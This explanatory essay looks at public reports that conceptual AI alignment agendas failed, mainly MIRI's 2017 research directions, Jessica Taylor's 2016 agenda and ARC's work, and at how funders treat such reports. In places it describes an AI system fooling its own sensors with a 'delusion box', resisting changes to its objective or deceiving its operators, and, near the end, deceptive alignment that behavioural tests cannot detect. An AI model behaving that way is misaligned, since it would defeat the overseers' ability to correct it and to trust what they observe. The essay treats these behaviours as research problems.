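# Public reports that a conceptual AI alignment agenda has failed: what they say, what they are worth, and whether funders reward them

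## What is a conceptual alignment agenda, and when has one failed?

AI alignment research tries to steer advanced AI systems "to reliably act as we intend them to", without unintended harmful behaviour (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). Much of this research is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something about the training, and measure what the model then does. A conceptual alignment agenda is a programme of alignment research that relies mainly on argument, definition and proof instead. For example, a group may try to define what it would mean for a machine to accept correction, or to prove that a certain learning procedure makes only a limited number of mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has produced several such agendas.

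Capable people can work on an agenda of this kind for years without success. Sometimes they then publish a failure report, a statement that the agenda did not work or no longer deserves their main effort, as MIRI did in 2020 about research it had begun in 2017. To judge whether such a report has any value to others and whether funders should reward it, we first need to establish what it means for conceptual work to fail.

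### Conceptual and experimental work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual alignment research as work whose results other people can't check by experiment or by formal methods such as proof. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he accepts that alignment may need a great deal of it.

By his definition a theorem is not conceptual, since mathematicians can check the proof. A wider usage that includes theorems fits MIRI's agendas better, because the usual doubt is whether a theorem's definitions capture the problem people were worried about, and a proof cannot settle that.

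The boundary between conceptual and experimental work is also not sharp. One reader, commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, objected that much of ordinary science depends on conceptual progress too. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and had found very different numbers, which are not useful until somebody works out what each one measures. Conceptual agendas therefore differ only in degree, in that they have few measurements to rely on when arguments fail to settle a question.

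### What an agenda looks like on paper

A research agenda is a list of open problems, with a reason for caring about each and some suggestions about where to start. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a current agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has this layout: a summary of each problem, a paragraph on why it matters, and a list of subproblems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI paper of 2016, set out eight problems in much the same way:

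1. Inductive ambiguity identification: how can a system notice that its training data do not settle a new case, and ask a person?
2. Robust human imitation: how can a system learn to imitate a person who is doing complex and difficult work?
3. Informed oversight: how can developers train a system to act in ways that a human overseer is able to judge accurately?
4. Generalizable environmental goals: how can a system pursue a state of the world and not merely a reading on its own sensors?
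5. Conservative concepts: how can a classifier learn a concept that leaves out freakish borderline cases?
6. Impact measures: what penalty would discourage side effects but leave the intended effects alone?
7. Mild optimization: how can a system stop once it has done the job well enough?
8. Averting instrumental incentives: how can designers remove the default incentives to deceive operators or to gather resources?

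Jessica Taylor named three assumptions behind the list in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk on the agenda: that future systems will resemble present machine learning, that human-level general AI will arrive within a couple of decades, and that building systems that carry out limited tasks is a good idea. She was not confident of all three. The first assumption separates the 2016 agenda from agent foundations, MIRI's older mathematical research on what agents are and how ideal ones reason, which does not assume anything about how the system works inside. The 2016 agenda also differs from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda published the same year by Dario Amodei and others, who chose problems that researchers could study by experiment on existing systems.

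The problem of environmental goals shows how the work goes. Suppose the task is to put a sandwich in a room, and the system observes the room through a camera and a scale. Taylor and colleagues take a state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich. They then look for a function φ that boils any state *S* down to a short list of numbers, and score each state by its closeness to *G*:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

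Whether this works now depends on the choice of φ. They first suggest choosing φ so that φ(S) predicts what the system would observe next, given its possible actions. This catches simple cheating. A photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale give the right readings for the moment, but moving the camera would reveal the photograph, so φ has different values for the real sandwich and the fake one.

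The proposal does not deal with the "delusion box". A system that unplugged its sensors and fed itself a simulated world could ensure that, whatever it did next, it observed exactly what it would have observed with a real sandwich. φ might then treat the two states as the same. Taylor and colleagues suggest preventing this by requiring that φ not change abruptly from one moment to the next. Just before the system enters the box, it could still back out and find no sandwich, so φ places that state far from *G*. Because φ cannot jump, it must also place the state inside the box far from *G*. They think the idea is worth exploring but say it still needs formalizing. A good month of this work may consist of a proposal, a counterexample and a repaired proposal, without any experiments.

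### Five things that "it failed" can mean

Somebody may refute the idea. Taylor and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that a system should settle for a good enough result. If such a system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as is physically possible, which meets the requirement. They also discuss a measure of impact that compares the world after the system acts with the world had it done nothing. A system building a house could lower its score by keeping the owner from moving in. An impossibility proof goes further than a counterexample because it rules out every solution that meets the stated conditions. AISI lists impossibility results among the contributions theory can make.

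The work may stall. Taylor and colleagues, writing about the problem of instrumental incentives, wanted a way to let humans switch a system's objective. The system should have an incentive to keep the switch working but no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, and it should hold reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. They knew of no design that met all these conditions. The work would have stalled if a group spent ten years on the problem without finding a design or proving that none exists.

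An agenda can make real progress and still be too slow. If it needs twenty years and advanced AI arrives in ten, it has failed for practical purposes, even if every theorem in it is true. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told reporters that progress on alignment in general was "not happening fast enough" relative to AI development, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

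The problem may be hard to state precisely. For example, a system might be shown 10,000 screwdrivers and asked to make another. The simplest possible concept of a screwdriver may include absurdly tiny ones, while the narrowest includes only the original 10,000. A "conservative" concept is supposed to fall sensibly between the two, but Taylor and colleagues say they are unsure what would count as a reasonable one. They are also unsure whether the notion picks out anything natural at all, and if it doesn't, there is no problem to solve.

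The researcher may also be a poor fit for the work. If a gifted experimenter spends two years trying to prove theorems and proves none, she has learned little about whether they can be proved, because the failure may reflect her own aptitude for theory.

Of these, only a refutation is decisive, because readers can check it without trusting its author and it remains valid over time. A stall can end with a good idea, a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can change, and a second researcher may state precisely what the first could not, or be better suited to the problem. But a refutation applies only to the claim it refutes. Taylor and colleagues describe the house with the excluded owner, then suggest another measure, which would use cause and effect to separate the intended consequences of a finished house from the rest. An agenda as a whole is harder to refute because it consists mostly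 of questions, which can't be disproved by counterexample. Somebody would have to show that the questions have no answers, or that the assumptions behind them are false.

### Why a stall can go unannounced

Outsiders can usually tell when experimental work has stalled, because the scores stop improving. A conceptual agenda has no scores, so outsiders need either milestones, which are results promised by a date, or a stopping criterion, which is a result or date named in advance at which the researchers will give up or change course. The 2016 paper has neither. Taylor and colleagues say which solutions they would reject, such as one that works only as long as the system fails to discover some fact, but not what would make them drop a problem. Taylor later explained in public why she left the agenda, though nothing in the paper required her to.

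Conceptual agendas have a serious reason to leave out milestones. In *The Plan*, an account of his research priorities, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people are still too confused about agency to recognise an improvement when they see one. He compares this to trying to reach the moon by improving the range of gliders. If he is right, early experiments can neither vindicate nor discredit a conceptual agenda. He expects the field to take about five years to go from not knowing what to ask to having a working set of tools, an estimate based on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling. He names one nearer target, algorithms for extracting abstractions, which he hopes to have ready to demonstrate in the first half of the following year, but he does not say what he would conclude if they were late. He also describes several routes to success and allows for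 others, so the failure of one need not count against the plan.

Slow progress by other people does not count against it either. Wentworth grants that MIRI's work on the theory of agency had gone slowly, but attributes this mostly to "not-quite-the-right-questions, in not-quite-the-right-ways". He may well be right, but anyone who takes up a stalled agenda can give the same reply at any time, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has stopped being reasonable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors. The people working on a stalled agenda may therefore not know that it has stalled.

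### What a grant buys

A grant for conceptual work buys mostly somebody's time. Four funders matter most to the question of who pays for it:

- Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. As Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains, it worked for most of its history for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer, which it also funds, called it the largest philanthropic funder in this area.
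- The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* counts more than 820 of them since 2017, for just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Its managers announced in 2026, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, that they were closing it.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, using outside evaluators, and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.
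- The Alignment Project, which AISI leads with a coalition of companies, governments and charities, awarded over £27 million to some 60 projects in its first round. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant and says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

A funder can pay for an attempt to solve an open problem but can't guarantee a solution. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, tells its donors to expect little or nothing from most of its grants and to count on an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

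That expectation is the first reason to treat a failure report as accountable output, which a funder can inspect and count as a return on its money. Suppose a researcher takes $40,000 for six months' work on impact measures and finds that every definition she tries fails on the same counterexample. Unless she publishes this, the next applicant may spend as much time and money rediscovering it. With a published report, other researchers can work on something else and the funder can move its money. When most grants produce no positive result, a funder that hears only about successes learns very little from most of its spending.

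However, a report of failure does not prove effort or competence. Someone who spent the six months idle can write that the approach did not work just as easily as someone who spent them working on it, and a weak researcher will honestly fail at a problem that a stronger one would have solved. A new theorem or a working tool is at least some evidence of both effort and competence, so a funder has reason to prefer it. The report can also do harm if it persuades others to leave a problem that needed only a better attempt.

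The objection is much weaker against a refutation than against the other kinds of failure. The example of the excluded house owner counts against that measure of impact no matter who thought of it or how little work it took. When an agenda stalls, the reader has to take the author's word that the attempt was serious.

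## What did MIRI say had failed, and what did it leave unsaid?

Readers of MIRI's 2020 failure report had to take a lot on trust, because MIRI had published almost none of the research the report covered. But MIRI had commented on that research every year since 2017, and in 2024 it described what came afterwards, so readers can compare what it expected at each point with what it later reported.

### The 2017 directions

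In early 2017 MIRI's senior staff decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would probably come sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo, which had beaten top human players at Go without any new conceptual breakthrough, and the money and talent entering the field. The staff did not agree on a date, and their combined estimates still left a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But the shorter forecasts changed which research could produce useful results in time. MIRI planned to spend the year on some "very preliminary and exploratory" new directions, to keep that work private at least until late 2017, and to decide in the fall how much more effort to put into it.

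Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, forecast how much progress its public research would make in 2017 in five areas, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI printed his forecasts alongside the forecasts and scores for the previous two years. For 2016, the forecast had been 3 in both error tolerance and value specification, the areas that covered most of the 2016 machine-learning agenda. MIRI scored the actual progress at 1 and 2, respectively. MIRI assigned these scores itself, but outsiders could at least check them against the published papers. Soares made no such forecast for the exploratory directions.

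By the end of the year MIRI (2017), in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, was looking for exceptional software engineers to help it try out ideas in code. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, gave the fullest public account of the new work's purpose. Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program adjusts the many numbers inside a network in small steps that reduce its errors. The finished network may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted a different low-level method that was just as broadly applicable but that people could understand and align from the start. It did not expect this method to be faster or more convenient than existing ones. It also wanted to work out parts of cognition in a form people could understand as cognition, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had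 yet put into a computational environment.

The work involved a lot of programming, much of it in Haskell. Researchers would build software, test their intuitions on it and revise them. The software was a means to what Soares called deconfusion, which is becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say coherently what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which ordinary students can now learn. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system at a goal, so the 2017 directions belong among conceptual agendas despite the engineering.

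Deconfusion is hard to observe from outside. Soares conceded that, for now, people would have to detect it mostly through abstract arguments, only weakly supported by demonstrations. He said many at MIRI had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not say what those feats were. He was still confident, and said that none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon" and that some hoped it might eventually lead to progress on every basic alignment problem.

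### Why MIRI kept the work private

In the 2018 post, MIRI also announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares's main argument was that publishing a successful theory of alignable optimization could speed up the development of the dangerous systems that MIRI worried about. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes nothing faster, and its inventor could publish it without helping anyone build more powerful computers. Probability theory cannot classify pictures on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A successful theory of alignable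 optimization might turn out like either of them, and MIRI could not tell in advance which.

Soares also argued from experience that researchers who knew their ideas might become public held back from thoughts whose consequences they had not yet examined. When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing said would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. He added that publishing would take time away from research and that few outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned their contents into a few equations.

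These are serious reasons, and Soares acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. He expected MIRI to have more trouble recruiting, to get less useful criticism from outside, and to find it harder to show donors that its work deserved support. He thought MIRI would probably face most of these drawbacks in full. The difficulty with donors had appeared by February 2020, when MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) acknowledged that several donors had told MIRI they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities.

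Soares did not discuss what would happen to the private work if it failed. He described rough notes that would one day become clear enough to share. If the notes never reached that point, the policy gave nobody a reason to release them, since failed work is rarely expected to bring a specific safety benefit. Other researchers could then unknowingly repeat the same attempt.

### "Steady progress" in 2019

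A year later, Soares gave a short progress report in *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser*, which asked donors for $1 million (MIRI, 2019). He said progress had been slower than he expected, but he had a sense of "steady progress", meaning that he felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would get stuck on something, stare at it for hours, and realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. He gave the hypothetical example of noticing that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

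He was disappointed that this had taken so long. He had expected "more exciting results sooner", and now expected them on the central obstacles "reasonably soon". He also warned that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. MIRI concluded that the work remained very worthwhile and that more people would speed it up. It was about to reach 20 research staff and planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

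Soares's forecast was the closest MIRI came to a public milestone for the 2017 directions. He gave no date and did not say what result would count, so nobody could have shown the following spring that he had missed it. His weekly sense of growing clarity also turned out to be a poor guide to whether the project would succeed. The clarity may have been an illusion, or it may have been genuine but come too slowly. Soares knows best how confused he felt, but that feeling is compatible with either explanation.

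### The statement of December 2020

Twelve months later MIRI gave up on the 2017 directions as its main effort. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020), a year-end review by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, announced the decision and quoted several paragraphs from Soares. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had "sufficient hope in it" to keep giving it their main efforts.

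This defines failure by what two people expected and how they planned to spend their time. Soares did not claim that anyone had found a counterexample, proved the goal impossible or run an experiment that came out badly, so a reader who wants to know whether the ideas were wrong has no result to examine. But he claimed only what he was in a position to know, and there is little reason to doubt that the two men had lost hope.

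Soares then named three possible causes and said he was uncertain which applied:

- MIRI may have implemented the project badly.
- The domain may be inherently difficult.
- The underlying theory may have flaws.

These possible causes lead to different decisions for anyone thinking of trying something similar. If MIRI implemented a sound idea badly, a better team should try again. If the domain is very hard, a new team would need much more time or an easier piece of the problem. If the theory is flawed, nobody should build on it until someone has found the flaw. Because Soares did not choose among the causes, his report gives no reason to prefer any of these decisions. A frank "I don't know" is more informative than a confident explanation that the evidence can't support, but he could still have listed the evidence for and against each cause, at least where it was safe to publish.

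Soares wrote that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult alignment seemed. He argued that alignment researchers work to a deadline and are better off dropping work that will miss it. The argument is reasonable, but its force depends on his estimates of when AGI will arrive and how difficult alignment is, and he gave neither in the statement. A reader who expected AGI in 2060 could have accepted everything Soares wrote and still thought the 2017 directions worth another decade. He also called this only "part of the reason", and the statement does not include the rest.

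Many people at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory underneath the projects and thought that someone might rescue the work by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. Soares and Yudkowsky had still dropped it as a main effort, because a rescue would take time away from finding something better. Some staff left MIRI because they had been particularly suited to the abandoned lines of research, some tried to rescue those lines, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI also said that losing confidence in its own project had not made it more confident in other people's.

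A later passage about working habits during the pandemic hints at how the decision came about. Many of the researchers had moved to quieter places outside Berkeley and lived near one another. Bourgon reported that this led to shorter feedback cycles, more effort on decisive experiments, and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 directions. Particular experiments therefore seem to have helped change the leaders' minds, but Bourgon did not describe any of them. Outsiders might have learned more about the three candidate causes from those experiments than from anything else in the post.

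MIRI reported the failure more bluntly on the forum LessWrong than in its newsletter. In its short LessWrong summary, MIRI repeated the words "largely failed" and reported that its "funding situation is good". In that month's newsletter, it wrote of "less concrete progress than we expected" and of "scaling back" the work. Both versions are accurate, and the newsletter linked to the full post, but someone who read only the newsletter could have mistaken the news for an ordinary shift of priorities.

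### Which research the statement covered

MIRI's statement covered only the 2017 directions, not agent foundations, the older line of research it had pursued alongside them. Much of the same post lists recent work in agent foundations, and MIRI picked out two items as especially interesting. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism concerns how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

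Even so, one reader took the 2020 post to mean that MIRI was giving up its current approach to agent foundations, and started an online discussion on that basis. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was still working on agent foundations and on embedded agency, the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. The employee wrote that the post scaled back only the "new research directions". The reader explained that he had used "agent foundations" broadly, for any attempt to understand agency at a fundamental level, and had not meant to suggest that MIRI had abandoned the original agenda.

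The misreading was easy to make, because MIRI had earlier stressed how much the two programmes had in common. Soares had described the new directions as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles, and had told people who were not excited by MIRI's work on decision theory or logical uncertainty that the new work would probably not excite them either. He had also solved the original version of a problem from the agent foundations agenda while working mainly on the new directions.

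Because of this overlap, a flaw in the theory behind the 2017 projects might also affect agent foundations, depending on which ideas the two shared. If MIRI only implemented the projects badly, that would imply nothing about the mathematics of agency. The employee's correction establishes which projects MIRI was cutting back, but readers can't tell from it whether the same mistake lies elsewhere, because MIRI had not published the theory.

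### From regrouping to policy

MIRI next set out its strategy in full in January 2024, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). According to the update, its staff spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, discussing AI risk with other researchers, and writing up many of their background views. They also continued both agent foundations and the 2017 directions on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it. So the project that had "largely failed" in 2020 continued in reduced form for some time afterwards. The update does not record whether anyone rescued part of it, or when the last of the work stopped.

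The search produced no new technical agenda that the leaders wanted to put first. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and communications. Bourgon, by then its chief executive, gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had foreseen, and those staff now found it more plausible that somebody could build AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI. The second reason was that MIRI's public outreach had gone better than expected, and politicians and the public had responded more sensibly than expected to the argument that AI could cause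 human extinction. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought policy work of this kind very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

By this point MIRI's pessimism extended beyond the 2017 directions to the whole field. Bourgon wrote that people had made little progress, relative to what was needed, on aligning smarter-than-human systems, "including at MIRI". In a status report that December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research at MIRI and across the field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgement is about speed and is little evidence about whether particular results are true. It also depends on MIRI's forecast of when AGI will arrive, so a researcher with a different forecast can reject it without disputing anything that happened at MIRI.

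A footnote to the January update nearly answers one of the questions Soares had left open in 2020. According to MIRI, he and Yudkowsky now believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of cognitive ability, but should first find ways to make humans smarter and leave the problem to those smarter people. This view fits inherent difficulty of the domain better than it fits bad implementation or a flawed theory. But MIRI did not present it as an explanation of why the 2017 directions failed, and the two men may have formed it for other reasons.

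Another footnote records that Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme according to Harlan Stewart's April 2024 newsletter, disagreed with the overall choice of priorities. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought it had a greater advantage in research over the medium and long term. She wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work. She would have redirected the research towards questions that regulators faced, such as how to write safety standards that use sound measurements, and used MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks. She also expected that persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists would achieve more over the next one to three years than substantial regulation would.

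Organisations rarely print a senior manager's disagreement in their own strategy statements, and doing so shows outsiders that the decision was contested. In 2020 MIRI had reported that "many" of its people retained some hope, but it named only Soares and did not give their reasons. However, Thiergart objected to the priority given to research, and she did not offer a competing account of why the 2017 directions had gone badly.

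### Two endings in 2024

MIRI closed two other projects that spring and summer and explained both closures in its newsletters. The *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported the end of the Visible Thoughts Project, which MIRI had announced in November 2021. The project was meant to build a new kind of data set for training AI models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI had offered a bounty of more than $1 million, partly hoping to attract someone who could build an organization to produce the data, so that its own leaders would not have to supervise.

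"Neither hope played out", MIRI wrote, and machine learning had changed in the meantime, so a data set that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI explained in a few sentences what it wanted, what it tried, and why finishing late would be little better than not finishing. Someone planning a similar bounty can learn that a large sum of money may not produce a capable organiser. MIRI left out how much data its writers had completed and how much of the money it had spent, but the account is still much more specific than the one it gave of the 2017 directions. Unlike that work, this project had a concrete product and a public announcement at the start, and MIRI had less to keep secret.

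The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure but had its own restricted funding, but decided against both. They praised the team for "stellar work" and for a true attempt at a crucial problem, and announced that Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers.

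MIRI called the separation "parting ways", which makes it sound more mutual than it was for Abram Demski, a member of the team. He wrote that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Dealing with the decision process, and later looking for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

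MIRI objected that agent foundations would not produce results soon enough. Neither account says that the work had reached a dead end. As with the 2017 directions, the leaders made the decision because they had lost hope. But the agent foundations team had published its mathematics, so others can read it and decide whether to continue the work.

### What outsiders still do not know

Outsiders know the three broad aims of the 2017 directions, the programming language, and a few hints about the mathematics. They do not know which alternative to gradient descent MIRI tried or how far it got, which alignment problems MIRI put into software, what the decisive experiments of 2020 tested, or what Soares thought might be wrong with the theory. MIRI called the directions its largest focus of the preceding few years. It expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020, but gave no separate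 figure for the directions.

People who worked at MIRI have added little. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his nondisclosed research as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer who has since left, wrote that he worked around the edges of MIRI's research and looked for obstacles he could remove for the others. Neither explained the central idea. No former employee appears to have published a technical account of the 2017 directions.

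A current employee was franker about the outcome in a later comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, by MIRI (2025). An outsider had asked which past projects had failed and whether they had been worth trying. Speaking personally and not for MIRI, the employee named "the research push of 2020/2021", an ambitious project for many people, built on a speculative idea. The employee called it "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". This sounds like the 2017 directions, but MIRI had already cut those back by 2021, so the employee may have misremembered the dates or meant some other project. An outsider can't easily find out which, because there is no public record of the work.

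The same employee thought people overrated secrecy as the reason MIRI reported so little. MIRI also wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one at length, and was content to rely on donors who would accept that. In the employee's view, donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. This arrangement is fair to MIRI and its donors, but other researchers had no part in it, and they also could have benefited from learning what had gone wrong.

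MIRI could arguably have published more after 2020 without abandoning its reasons for secrecy. Soares still had some hope in the theory, so the worry that it might help somebody build more powerful AI remained. Writing up a failed project also takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next one. But in the 2018 post, Soares had conceded that the danger of publishing matters less if AGI is close. When existing methods are already on the brink of AGI, a new theory of optimization has little time to influence how people build it. By 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years, and some thought that existing methods might need few further advances. On MIRI's own reasoning, then, danger had become a weaker reason for secrecy. A few pages on what MIRI had tried and where it got stuck would also have taken far less time to write than a full set of papers.

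In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Thomas Kwa looked back on a different, later MIRI project, his research with Soares into idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. In a few plain sentences, he said which part of the research process he thought had gone wrong, which Soares had not done in 2020. Most of the time the group would examine a problem, find that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to months. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output, although he had learned to think more concretely about cognition. He thought the project had produced too few concrete problems to work on and was unclear about how it would do any good, and he went part-time when he recognised the shortage of problems. His remarks are one participant's view and are not evidence about the 2017 directions.

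## How have researchers explained giving up an agenda they worked on?

Two researchers have explained much more fully than MIRI did why they gave up an agenda. In 2017 Jessica Taylor explained why she had stopped working on the machine-learning agenda she led at MIRI. In 2025 David Matolcsi explained why he no longer believed in the plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group where he had worked for a little over a year.

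A researcher's departure alone is weak evidence about whether an agenda works. Abram Demski lost his job in 2024 because MIRI closed his team. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, was away from it for about two years before returning to run it. Taylor and Matolcsi are more informative because they named the problems they could not solve and said why they thought those problems were so hard.

### Taylor on the 2016 machine-learning agenda

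Taylor was the first author of *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS) and officially led the work on its eight problems. She explained why she stopped in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017).

Her most concrete ideas were about inductive ambiguity identification, the problem of noticing cases that the training data leave open. She came to think this line of work was a dead end, though she was not highly confident. She and others had also thought about many of the remaining problems and understood them slightly better, but their understanding was still vague and had not brought them closer to solutions. She linked to her research forum posts on some of the ambiguity identification ideas but did not say what had blocked those ideas, so anyone who hopes to repair them has to find the obstacle first.

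She was more specific about why the agenda as a whole had gone slowly. She said the problems were very difficult, and she blamed the way she had chosen them. She had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable. Usually an existing approach had a known flaw, and she had a vague intuition that something better must be possible, perhaps because humans do it differently. Such arguments turned out not to identify problems that anyone could make progress on.

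Taylor thought agent foundations had done better. She listed progress on decision theory, on how a system can trust reasoners that it cannot fully predict, and on logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Researchers had started work on these problems with a strong intuition that a solution existed. Even before MIRI found logical induction, for example, a researcher could suspect that some procedure would get the probabilities right in the limit. Taylor granted that a strong intuition can be wrong, but it has a definite model behind it, which researchers test by working on the problem.

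The two programmes also differed in whether anyone could recognise a solution. Taylor said agent foundations had a clearer "aesthetic" for this, while she was not sure that a recognisable mathematical statement of the problem of environmental goals existed. In the sandwich example, each repair dealt with the latest counterexample, but the 2016 paper did not specify what a finished solution would have to prove.

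Her comparison has a weakness, and she gave part of the reason herself. She wrote that the 2016 agenda was "going for the throat" because it tried to solve the whole alignment problem on the assumption that powerful machine learning was available. Agent foundations did this to a lesser extent. A programme that takes on smaller, cleaner problems can be expected to prove more theorems, but that does not make it the better route to aligned AI. MIRI's leaders later lost hope in agent foundations as well.

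The eight problems also did not get a thorough test, because they had only part of their leader's attention for about a year. Taylor wrote that she had mostly done other things while she was the official lead, including work on logical induction and on why Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this was mostly the right choice, and perhaps related to the difficulty of the problems, since other topics kept feeling better to work on. She added that she strongly prefers theory to experiment and that these problems did not suit pure theory. Her report therefore describes stalled work, problems that are hard to state, and possibly a poor fit between the researcher and the work. It does not refute the agenda, and an experimenter could reasonably conclude that the problems are still worth trying.

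Taylor's conclusions also went beyond the agenda. She had come to believe that the essential problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, and that formalising current ideas would fail because the ideas were confused. Her main evidence was that, after long thought, she could not picture a satisfying solution. When she tried to imagine a particular method and a proof that gave high confidence in it, she could not say what the proof's premises or conclusion would be. This evidence is introspective, like Nate Soares's weekly sense of growing clarity about the 2017 directions. But MIRI had published the problems Taylor worked on, so other people can attempt the same exercise and see whether they do better.

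She had also turned against working within any single agenda, because every one she knew of, including Christiano's and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, either contained seemingly impossible problems or ignored large parts of the subject. She had once counted it in the 2016 agenda's favour that outsiders could understand the research, but she now gave this less weight. Research that outsiders understand attracts people, money and prestige. But outsiders are worse at telling good alignment research from bad, she argued, so researchers who need their approval will feel pressure to do worse work.

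Taylor had given up the plan of working through the paper's problems, but she was still thinking about how to use machine learning safely. She also still recommended the paper, especially to people who had not spent much time on AI safety and would benefit from a list of problems and possible approaches. She advised newcomers from machine learning to start with problems from several agendas, including this one, while forming their own view of how to solve the whole problem.

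### What ARC was trying to build

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and it became known as unusually theoretical and abstract, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Matolcsi worked there from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write public accounts of the agenda, but he kept putting this off because he could never describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the colleagues who understood them best. After leaving, he wrote three posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

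The agenda was motivated by concern about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Behavioural tests cannot expose such a model, because it gives the same answers as an honest one until misbehaving would serve that goal. ARC therefore wanted to explain *why* a model behaves well, using the numbers inside it.

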